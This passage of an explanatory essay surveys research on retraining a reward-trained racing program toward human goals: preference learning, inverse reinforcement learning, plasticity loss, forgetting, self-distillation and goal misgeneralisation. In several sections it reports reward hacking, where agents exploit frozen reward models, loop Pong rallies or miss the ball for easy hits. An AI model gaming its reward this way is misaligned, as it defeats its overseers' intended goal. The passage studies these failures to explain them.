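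A program supplied the comparisons behind these figures. When contractors did the judging, results were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of pairs, but these errors seriously hurt results only in Montezuma's Revenge. Most of the other problems came from sensible judgements that didn't match the game's scoring. Contractors marked down clips in which the character in Montezuma's Revenge died, although the game doesn't deduct points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart.

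### Why the teacher has to stay

Reward hacking, the weakness that worried Leike and colleagues most, appeared in these games too. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had been trained alongside them, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where their predicted reward kept rising while their actual scores collapsed.

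Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept repeating the same rally indefinitely. The early clips came from a weak player, so the reward model had learned only the part of the game that such a player reaches.

Continued feedback fixes this because the loophole shows up in new clips as soon as the agent starts using it, and people can mark those clips down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. During ordinary training, their agents sometimes got worse for a while as predicted reward rose, but they recovered. Continued feedback works only if people can see the fault in a clip of about two seconds and the fault does no harm before they see it. A racing program that finds a loophole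 on a public road may injure someone before the next round of comparisons, so this kind of teaching belongs in a simulator or on a closed track.

The frozen reward models failed with agents that started untrained. A contest-trained program is already good at finding ways to score, so it might find the loopholes sooner, although none of these experiments measured that. It might also keep trying to exploit them for a while after people had corrected the reward model.

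### Two rewards that explain the same route

The instructor's driving is also evidence about her reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses behaviour to infer a reward that would make that behaviour the best choice. The reward may carry over to a new place where the recorded actions are useless. For example, her dislike of traffic lights can guide the choice of route in any town, even one without the church where she turned left.

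But several rewards usually fit the same choices. Suppose she always takes the ring road, which takes 6 minutes, even though the high street would take 4, because the high street has three traffic lights and three pedestrian crossings. Her choice fits both reward A, which deducts 1 per minute and 1 per traffic light, and reward B, which deducts 1 per minute and 1 per crossing.

| Route | Reward A | Reward B |
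|---|---|---|
| Home town, ring road: 6 minutes | −6 | −6 |
| Home town, high street: 4 minutes, 3 lights, 3 crossings | −7 | −7 |
| New town, ring road: 6 minutes | −6 | −6 |
| New town, centre: 4 minutes, 3 lights | −7 | −4 |

Rewards A and B both predict every drive she makes at home, so recording more drives there won't favour either one. In the new town, the program would take the ring road under A and go through the centre under B. A reward of zero for everything also fits her drives, because it makes every route equally good.

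Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each step of a drive of fixed length, doesn't change the ranking of policies. The ambiguity between A and B matters, but the instructor can remove it by driving in the new town. In general, a learner that watches a perfectly rational teacher in enough different environments can narrow the possible rewards down to those that differ only in these harmless ways.

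### A teacher who may not be rational

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner doesn't know how rational the teacher is. People forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and act on false beliefs. A learner therefore has two unknowns to find from one set of behaviour. One is the reward $R$. The other is the *planner* $p$, meaning whatever process turns the person's reward into a policy, with all its biases. The pair has to reproduce the observed policy:

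$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner $p$ satisfies this equation, because $p$ can produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward it receives.

Three explanations fit the instructor's choice of the ring road. She may dislike traffic lights and plan sensibly. She may love traffic lights and plan so badly that she always does the opposite of what she wants. Or she may want nothing and drive that way out of habit. All three predict the same drives in every town, so sending her to new towns no longer helps us distinguish them.

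The usual response in science is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here either. Measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Habit with no reward is very short to describe once the policy is known, and so is the claim that she is perfectly rational and her reward is 1 for doing whatever she does. A realistic account of human biases and wishes takes far longer. The backwards explanation is hardly longer than the true one. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

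$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

so two minus signs turn a correct account of her wishes into its exact reverse without changing a single prediction. The result depends on which programming language one uses to measure length, and an artificial language could make the true explanation the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to hold for any reasonable one.

The practical loss can be large. If nothing is known about the reward, then for any policy the learner adopts, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could suffer. Avoiding this requires assuming something about people that their behaviour can't confirm, such as that they mostly get what they want in easy situations.

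Engineers make such assumptions all the time, and the theorem doesn't show that they are bad. The Bradley–Terry formula, for example, assumes that a person is more likely to choose the clip with more reward. A judge who always chose the worse clip would teach the model the reverse of her wishes, and no one could tell from her answers. Such a judge is very unlikely, but smaller departures from the assumption do occur, as when the contractors judged Pong by how often the paddle met the ball.

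### A teacher who means to teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) argues that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching when a machine shares a person's reward but has to learn it from her. Someone who makes coffee the quickest way never shows where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot boils dry.

They prove the point with a small game in which a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

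Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes only that $\theta$ is below one half. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth $90 \times 0.51 = 45.9$ to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 1.00. The robot now concludes that she has no preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

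Her best choice is to make one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between $41/92$ and $51/92$, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. She slightly misrepresents her exact taste because doing so leads the robot to the more useful action. A good teacher in this game therefore violates the assumption behind ordinary inverse reinforcement learning that her actions are the best ones for the task itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration on a grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert demonstration went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond where that spot was. The instructive demonstration also visited other valuable areas, and the robot made better choices after it, whether three or ten features determined the reward. The robot learned best when it expected the human to be somewhat imperfect. A robot that expected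 purely random actions learned nothing from them, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many rewards that had the same best route.

The "human" in these tests was an algorithm that knew how the robot would interpret its actions. A driving instructor doesn't know this, and the paper leaves open how two parties who haven't agreed on a code would arrive at one. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games, without needing to assume that the human is rational. In its larger games too, the best strategies were for the human to teach and for the robot to treat her actions as teaching.

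This answers the problem of rewards A and B. A robot that is uncertain about its reward has a reason to learn from the teacher, and a teacher who knows what it is unsure about can drive a route that shows which reward is right. It doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because the robot still starts with a set of possible rewards and a model of how the person acts, and if that model is wrong, the robot will misinterpret her behavior. Contest training also gives a system no reason to doubt that winning is the goal, so engineers would have to build the uncertainty in, and neither study began with a policy trained on some other reward.

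### What people do with a reward button

Experiments with people can test whether they teach in the way an algorithm expects. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning. Teachers could use the mouse to send a reward from −1 to 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show that the reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback on what Sophie had done. All but one of the teachers succeeded.

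Many of them used the button to advise Sophie on what to do next instead. Fifteen rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with either, so the reward can only have been advice to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object Sophie had last used.

The algorithm could not use such advice. Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon, and her teacher clicks on the bowl with a reward of 1. In this study, Q-learning moves a value 30% of the way towards the new evidence, so the value of putting down the spoon rises from 0 to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl does not change.

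People also gave mostly positive rewards, 69.8% on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, before Sophie had achieved much. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Frequent praise can also mislead a learner that adds up rewards. With the study's discount factor of 0.75, praise of 0.5 at every step is worth $0.5/(1 - 0.75) = 2$ in the long run, so a robot that got it for aimless actions would have no reason to finish the cake for a single reward of 1.

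The teachers changed their methods as they went along. Several stopped clicking on objects after noticing that it made no difference, since the software treated every reward alike. The teachers also gave rewards more often as the session went on because they could see that their teaching was working, although the algorithm would have gained more from early rewards.

Comparing clips removes the problem of generosity, because someone who likes everything she sees still has to say which of two clips she likes more, and equal praise for both cancels out. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because they found people more consistent at comparing clips than at scoring them. But people still used comparisons to give advice. Ibarz and colleagues' contractors preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere promising, much as Sophie's teachers rewarded the bowl on the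 shelf. The reward model then gave high reward for heading there, and the agents got stuck in what the researchers call "reward pits", repeating moves that led nowhere. Thomaz and colleagues suggest giving people a separate channel for advice about what to do next. The driving instructor could have one button for "that was better" and another for "now slow down".

### Reusing an old reward

Teaching by preference will be slow if every new environment needs thousands of fresh judgements, but a trained system may already contain information that could reduce the number. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents trained by reward pick up information about the preferences of people in their environment, and that extracting it lets a preference predictor learn from less data. The study did not train an agent on that predictor. A network that has only raced against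 copies of itself would have much less of this information to extract. Extraction is also not always easy, since Ibarz and colleagues found that copying weights from the policy into the reward model made training unstable.

Another possibility is to keep an old reward and learn only what is wrong with it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, leave the old reward $r_0$ unchanged and train a second network on preferences to supply a correction:

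$$\hat{r}(s,a) = r_0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r_0(s,a))$$

Suppose the old reward gives overtaking 0.8 and the correction for overtaking at a junction is −1. The total is then −0.2, so the program should not overtake there. On the open road, the correction can stay near zero.

The obvious alternative is to continue training the old reward network on preferences. Cao and colleagues tried this in a simulated button-pressing task, using a reward network learned from demonstrations, and the robot's success rate stalled at 20%. When they instead kept that network fixed and added a separate correction, the success rate reached 100%. They attribute the stall to the sudden change of training signal. The correction must stay between -1 and 1, so a large enough error in the old reward could in principle survive, but Cao and colleagues report that the method worked even with old rewards whose meaning had been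 reversed.

In the main experiments, the preferences came from a program with access to the true reward. The old rewards were also attempts at the same task, whether written by hand, generated by a language model or inferred from demonstrations. A racing reward is a harder case because it is a good attempt at a different task.

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries preferences from one task to another. The researchers collected 100 human comparisons between clips for each of a few old tasks, usually three, such as closing a drawer or opening a door. They used these to train a reward model and a network that represents each pair of clips by how the two differ in quality. The network is also trained to leave out which task the clips came from. Nobody judges clips from the new task. Instead, the software matches each new pair to similar old pairs and reuses the human answers for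 those.

The software gives a borrowed answer less weight if it is doubtful. Suppose old pairs in which people preferred the first clip account for 70% of a new pair's match, and the new pair is twice as far from the old data as is typical. The software records a preference for the first clip and gives it a weight of $0.7 \times e^{-2}$, or about 0.09. If the new pair were as close to the old data as possible, the weight would be 0.7.

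In simulation, robots trained this way did about as well as robots trained on the new task's true reward, and sometimes better. Success rates fell by 5 to 15 percentage points when the old judgements were about a different robot. The researchers then moved the policies to a physical arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and put an object into a container in 6 of 10. With an earlier method that matches the raw recordings directly, the arm succeeded twice at stacking and once at the container task.

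According to the abstract, the method equals or beats training with real human feedback. But the strong competitor received simulated answers based on the true reward. The only competitor with human answers on the new task had 100 of them and used a method designed for about ten thousand answers across ten tasks. So the study shows that human judgements on old tasks can replace simulated judgements on a new one, but it gives weaker evidence of how they compare with collecting human judgements on the new task.

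The preferences that carried over seem to have been fairly general. The clips people preferred showed faster approaches to the object, straighter paths and, to a lesser degree, smoother movement, all of which are good in nearly any task for a robot arm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that transfer remains an open problem when doing the new task well depends on something absent from all the old ones. Judgements about crossroads might therefore help at a roundabout, where giving way also matters, but judgements about racing lines would not, because no pair of racing clips differs in how well the car gives way.

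*PrefO2O* reuses the judgements and trains a new policy from scratch, whereas the racing program's owners want to keep their skilled policy and need a new reward for it. Christiano's, Ibarz's and Cao's groups all trained their policies for the task at hand, so their results don't show how much a champion's existing skill would speed up learning from a new reward, or how much its old habits would interfere.

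## Does the network stay trainable, and what does it forget?

The racing program's owners could keep its policy and train it further, on a new reward or on the instructor's recordings. But the network may have lost so much plasticity that even good lessons barely improve it. Or it may learn to give way at junctions but lose its ability to corner, which is called *forgetting*. Engineers can often restore plasticity by resetting part of the network, but that may cause forgetting.

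To test for lost plasticity, researchers give the same lessons to a trained network and to one without that training. Fu and colleagues did roughly this, though with only one kind of lesson. Example answers improved a model without reward training but harmed a reward-trained one.

### How training can make a network rigid

A network consists of units, each of which computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and, in a common design, outputs $\max(0, z)$. If training pushes $z$ below zero for every input, the unit always outputs 0. The slope that training uses to adjust the weights feeding that unit is then also 0, so later lessons leave those weights unchanged. As more units become inactive, less of the network can still learn.

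Long training also tends to make weights larger. Many training methods take steps of roughly fixed size, and a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

A network can also overfit to its earliest experience. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience and trained its networks on them 100,000 times. The robot never recovered, even with ordinary training afterward. As a remedy, they reset the last layers of the network, or all of it, at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. The network lost its skill at each reset but soon relearned it from the stored experience.

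Dohare and colleagues studied much longer histories in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained image networks on thousands of tasks in a row, and each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. In one case accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a network with no hidden layers. The same problem appeared in reward training, where a simulated robot's performance got worse as the floor's friction kept changing. Their remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps resetting a very small share of the units, chosen from those that contribute least, which preserves most of what the network has learned.

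Juliani and Ash later studied the family of methods that includes PPO in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They found that plasticity loss was common when the environment changed, and that several remedies from other settings failed or made things worse. Methods that keep renewing the network's weights worked more consistently.

These studies make it plausible that a champion would be hard to retrain, since millions of races against improving opponents resemble a long series of changing tasks. But in each study, the later training was the same kind as the earlier training, with no human teacher. A full reset would be a poor remedy for the racing program unless its owners still had the simulator or recordings it would need to relearn to drive.

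### Too many examples before the reward

The clearest recent evidence from language models comes from training in the reverse order, with examples first and reward second. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on example solutions to mathematics problems. One version went through the examples twice and another 32 times, and both then received the same reward training. The first version's average score rose 7.9 points, from 9.1 to 17.0. The second started at 10.0 and gained only 4.9.

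The over-trained version had become extremely confident, putting nearly all its probability on a single next token. A short calculation shows why confidence can slow reward training. Suppose the racing program waits at a junction with probability $p$, and waiting now earns 1 point more than pulling out. On average, policy-gradient training pushes the score for waiting up in proportion to

$$p(1-p)$$

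This push is 0.25 if the program waits half the time, about 0.02 if it waits 2% of the time, and about 0.001 if it waits once in a thousand attempts. It shrinks because the program rarely tries the action that would earn the reward. Behavioural cloning avoids this because its push is $1-p$, which is close to 1 in the last case.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the over-trained model received larger training signals than the other model, but its weights still moved less, so confidence isn't the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that training on too many examples had pushed the model into a region where small changes in the weights have abrupt effects.

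Their remedy averages each weight with its value from before training on the examples, then resets the units most responsible for the overconfidence to their earlier values. This lowered the model's score to 5.4, but reward training then raised it to 17.5, slightly above the moderately trained version's score. The differences were much smaller in a second experiment, on a larger model that had to use software tools. The final averages were 52.5 for the over-trained model, 53.8 for the moderately trained one and 53.9 after the remedy.

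The remedy requires a useful earlier network to average with. Language models have one because they first learn from a large body of text. A racing program that learned entirely by self-play started from random weights, so averaging with those would probably destroy its skill.

### Copying costs more old skill than reward does

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a network forgets when it learns from demonstrations and when it learns from reward. They taught a language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and taught a network controlling a simulated robot arm to pick up a can. Some copies trained on demonstrations, mostly correct solutions by other AI systems. Others trained on their own attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks,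 including common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

The copies trained by reward improved at the new task and kept nearly all their old skills. The copies trained on demonstrations could reach similar accuracy only by losing old skills, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses of those skills. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies with different settings, so one badly chosen setting can't explain the gap. Larger models of 7 and 14 billion parameters had the same trade-off when they learned chemistry from demonstrations.

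In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in other models and tasks. They taught models to follow detailed instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or use arithmetic to reach a target from given numbers. After teaching each skill, they tested the others, along with harder mathematics and safety. The table gives changes in percentage points, and a negative loss means the old skills improved slightly.

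| Model and new task | Gain from demonstrations | Old skills lost | Gain from reward | Old skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

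Models learned instruction-following better from demonstrations than from reward. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models were then less accurate on the new task.

None of these starting models had been trained to win contests. According to their developers, the Qwen2.5 models had learned from more than a million examples and then from preferences and rewards, and the Llama models from examples and preferences. The reward training was mainly meant to make the Qwen2.5 models' answers more helpful. The robot network had learned from demonstrations alone.

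### Learning from one's own attempts

Reward training differs from copying in several ways, and both groups tried to find out which difference matters. For example, reward training penalises bad attempts, whereas copying uses only good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore tested a version of reward training that only raised the probability of the model's own successful answers. It preserved old skills about as well as ordinary reward training. A model trained on both good and bad answers from other models forgot about as much as one trained by plain copying.

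The advantage therefore seems to come from *on-policy* training, meaning training on what the learner itself has just produced. The answers have to be recent. When Chen and colleagues trained models on correct answers the models had written before training began, the models still forgot a great deal. They forgot little or nothing when the researchers collected a fresh set of answers before each pass through the problems.

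This favours teaching methods in which the racing program drives and the instructor reacts. Preference feedback followed by reward training is fully on-policy. DAgger is partly on-policy, because the program's own driving produces the situations but the instructor supplies the actions. Neither group tested DAgger, so it's unclear how much of the protection it would keep.

### Distance from the starting policy

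Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$ to the trained policy $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_a \pi_0(a) \log \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

This is the divergence in one situation, and the researchers average it over situations from the new task.

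Suppose the racing program can stop at a junction by braking early or late, and both are safe. It brakes early 80% of the time. A reward for stopping safely treats the two alike, so reward training can leave the proportions as they are, with a divergence of 0. The instructor usually brakes late. If the program copies her until it brakes late 90% of the time, the divergence is

$$0.8 \log \frac{0.8}{0.1} + 0.2 \log \frac{0.2}{0.9} \approx 1.66 - 0.30 = 1.36$$

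The copied policy is no safer than the old one, but training has changed the network much more to get there.

The researchers tested the idea on a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They trained a network to recognise clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even number was a correct label for an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

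They also calculated which correct labels would move the network's policy least and trained a copy on those. It forgot even less than the copy trained by reward. Demonstrations can therefore cause little forgetting if they stay close to what the learner already does, but a human teacher has no easy way to calculate them.

A proof for an idealised case explains why reward training keeps a policy close to where it started. With rewards of 0 and 1, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy that diverges least from the starting one. It does so by raising the probability of successful attempts in proportion to how often the policy already makes them. The proof measures divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, and assumes a family of policies simpler than those of a real neural network.

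Chen and colleagues dispute how generally divergence predicts forgetting. Across their smaller models, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. When a small Llama model learned general knowledge from its own earlier answers, the divergence was 39 and it lost 34.6 points on old skills. When it learned from another model's answers, the divergence was 48, but it lost only 28.9 points. Divergence separated reward training from copying, but did not reliably show which kind of copying caused more forgetting.

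The choice between waiting and pulling out is also less favourable to reward training than the choice between early and late braking. Suppose the program waits 2% of the time and the instructor wants at least 90%. Only one action is acceptable and the program rarely takes it, so any method that produces exactly 90% has a divergence of about 2.16. Chen and colleagues found something similar in a simulation with simple bell-shaped distributions. Even the counterpart of reward training forgot old behaviour when the new behaviour was far from anything the policy already did. Teaching a new goal may therefore erase more old skill than these experiments suggest, since their starting models could already do parts of the new task.

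### Copying the teacher's style

A human teacher has habits unrelated to the lesson. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ask whether copying such habits can make a learner forget, even if every demonstration is correct. In their mathematical model, a question has two possible answers, such as yes and no, and each answer has several equally good wordings. Each wording's score adds a score for its answer to a score for its style, and the learner gives the wording with the highest total.

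Suppose that "no" is the correct answer to an old question and scores 0.4 higher than "yes". The model then trains on a new task whose teacher strongly prefers one way of saying yes. If that training also adds 0.7 to the score of that wording on the old question, the wording now beats every version of "no", and the model gets the old question wrong even though it has learned nothing false.

Liang and colleagues prove that this can happen to a learner that starts with perfect accuracy and no preferred style. The new task's inputs must differ on average from a neutral centre, and the teacher must prefer one answer more strongly than the other. Rewarding correct answers instead leaves the style part at zero, and the learner keeps its perfect accuracy. The proof covers only a simple linear model with exact updates, but it suggests that an instructor with strong driving habits could do better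 by judging outcomes than by having the program copy her.

### A model that teaches itself from a demonstration

Many teachers have demonstrations to offer but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to train on-policy from demonstrations alone. Their method, Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning, uses the fact that a language model can often follow an example in its context window before any training on it. It uses the same model in two roles:

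1. The student receives a question and writes an answer without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher receives the same question together with an expert's demonstration, and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. The teacher doesn't write an answer. The software runs it over the student's answer and records the probability it would give to each possible next token.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
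5. The teacher's weights move a few percent of the way towards the student's, so that the teacher improves slowly too.

After training, the student works without the demonstration. The method amounts to a reward for each token $y$,

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the question with the answer so far and $c$ is the demonstration. If seeing the demonstration raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, the reward is $\log 6$, or about 1.8. If it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the reward is about −0.8.

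The method works only if the demonstration makes the model a good teacher. On the software-tool task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems alone and all of them when shown the relevant demonstration. The teacher's policy also diverged from the original model about half as much as the policy of a model trained by copying (0.68 versus 1.26).

In the table, "old skills" is the average over six unrelated benchmarks, on which the model scored 65.5% before any lesson.

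| New task | Accuracy before | Copying: new task | Copying: old skills | Self-distillation: new task | Self-distillation: old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 53.4 | 70.2 | 64.5 |
| Software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 70.6 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 60.2 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught each task better than copying and preserved nearly all the old skills. When one model learned the three tasks in turn through self-distillation, it could still do the earlier ones, whereas copying each new task made it lose much of what it had learned from the previous one. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. After self-distillation, it answered 98% of questions that depended only indirectly on the new facts, compared with 80% after copying.

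The method takes about four times as long as copying, and it depends on the learner's ability to use an example. A model with 3 billion parameters did worse with the method than with copying, but a 7-billion model did 4 points better and a 14-billion model 7 points better. The method also worked poorly for large changes in behaviour, such as turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. A racing program that has never learned to use a demonstration it is shown could not act as the teacher.

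### When the pupil has been trained by reward

One experiment in the same study comes close to the main question. Shenfeld and colleagues took Olmo-3-7B-Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and taught it medicine from demonstrations that gave answers without the reasoning. The model's developers had already trained it on examples, then on preferences, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check.

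Copying demonstrations lowered the reward-trained network's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average answer from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same demonstrations raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length. The drop from copying resembles what Fu and colleagues found, but here the network could still learn, so the problem was the copying. Copying was at a particular disadvantage in this test because the short demonstrations also taught the network to stop reasoning.

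Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, got worse results when they taught a model something it already did well. They used five models that reason at length and let the teacher see full solutions to mathematics problems. Every student model's average accuracy on competition problems fell.

| Model | Before (%) | After self-distillation (%) |
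|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

The Olmo model, which lost the least, is the one with clearly documented reward training of its own. The first three Qwen models learned to reason mainly by imitating larger, reward-trained models.

With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better, but at 32,000 or more they generally did worse than before. Kaur and colleagues attribute this to the teacher being given the solution. A student working on a hard problem often finds mistakes by writing "wait" and going back to check a step. The teacher doesn't need to recheck its steps, so it gives such words a low probability, and training makes the student less likely to use them. In one answer that ended up correct, the teacher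 strongly penalised the word "but" at the point where the student began to reconsider.

Comparisons support this explanation but don't prove it. The smallest Qwen model improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when it learned from a larger model that could not see the solutions, and fell to 35.0% when the larger model could see them. It also used "wait" about a third less often in the second case. Teachers that saw only the final answer did less harm than those that saw the full solution, so a short hint may sometimes work better than a complete demonstration.

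The medical and mathematical results are consistent, because the Olmo model had much more to learn about medicine than about mathematics. But the medical results don't show whether the model got worse at mathematics, and Kaur and colleagues did not test whether models keep old skills while learning a new subject. So a reward-trained model might learn medicine from demonstrations but get worse at the hard problems it had practised longest.

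## Which goal does the agent pursue after it has been taught?

A network that keeps its old skills through later lessons may also keep the goal it learned with them. The driving instructor can't look inside the racing program to find out. She sees it wait at the junctions where she taught it, and has to guess from that what it will do at the others.

### Wrong goal, wrong reward or missing skill

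Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by an agent's behaviour, without requiring the network to represent a goal internally or to want anything. An agent's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if an observer could say that the agent, without further tuning, does that task well there. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal and not the intended one.

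The capability requirement excludes cases where the agent is simply incompetent. DeepMind's expert-following agent got stuck near the top of the map when the researchers turned its view upside down. No goal explains that behaviour, so it counts as a failure of skill.

When a reward is badly specified, the feedback favours the wrong behaviour, so an agent that learned from it perfectly would still act wrongly. In goal misgeneralisation, all the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal. The table shows how each fault might look in a program that has had lessons at junctions.

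| Fault | Feedback during the lessons | Behaviour at a new junction |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified reward | Rewards short waits | Edges out early, as the reward encouraged |
| Missing skill | Correct | Stops in the middle of the junction in fog |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Correct, but fits two goals | Waits only if pulling out would cause a crash |

By this definition, the racing program's behaviour before any lessons belongs in the first row, because the program was rewarded for winning and still tries to win on the road. Goal misgeneralisation becomes possible once the instructor starts teaching, because her lessons can all be correct and still fit a goal she never intended. The program's behaviour is then ambiguous to her, just as her choice of the ring road was ambiguous to a program trying to infer her reward.

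### A teacher who is always wrong

Shah and colleagues paired DeepMind's agent with an "anti-expert", which always visited the coloured spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and scored far lower than a policy that acted at random, which would usually get 0 or 1.

The agent could observe its losses, because its latest reward was one of its inputs. It would have done better to follow its partner to the first two spheres and start exploring after the penalty at the second. But its weights were fixed during the test, so a penalty could change its behaviour only if it had learned in training to leave its partner after one. It had no reason to learn this, because its training partners were competent.

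This agent is easy to teach because it follows its partner, which is also why it can't reject bad teaching. When the teacher is competent, an agent that aims for the correct order behaves the same way as one that just follows its partner, so tests with good teachers can't distinguish the two. A racing program that follows its partner might learn to wait at junctions after a few minutes behind an instructor, but it would pick up a drunk driver's mistakes just as readily.

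One remedy is the wider range of partners that the agent's developers suggested, but Shah and colleagues give no results for it. Bad partners would also have to appear often enough to affect what the agent learns. Suppose an agent that follows its partner scores 10 points with a good partner and −10 with a bad one, while an agent that checks its reward and explores when necessary scores 10 and 4. If one partner in a thousand is bad, checking raises the average score by only 0.014 points, which could easily be too small a difference for the agent to learn from.

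### What every lesson had in common

A partner's competence is one of many things that may never vary during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example from CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random more often during training made this behavior less common. Shah and colleagues repeated the test and also found that more varied training prevented it.

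Human examples can have the same weakness. Shah's group gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about simple sums such as $x + y - 3$. In each one, the computer prompted for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. Gopher handled new sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions were to give the answer once it had the values of all the variables. But every example had included a question, so a rule of always asking at least one fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did. Gopher was not trained to win contests, but the example is relevant because all the demonstrations it received were correct.

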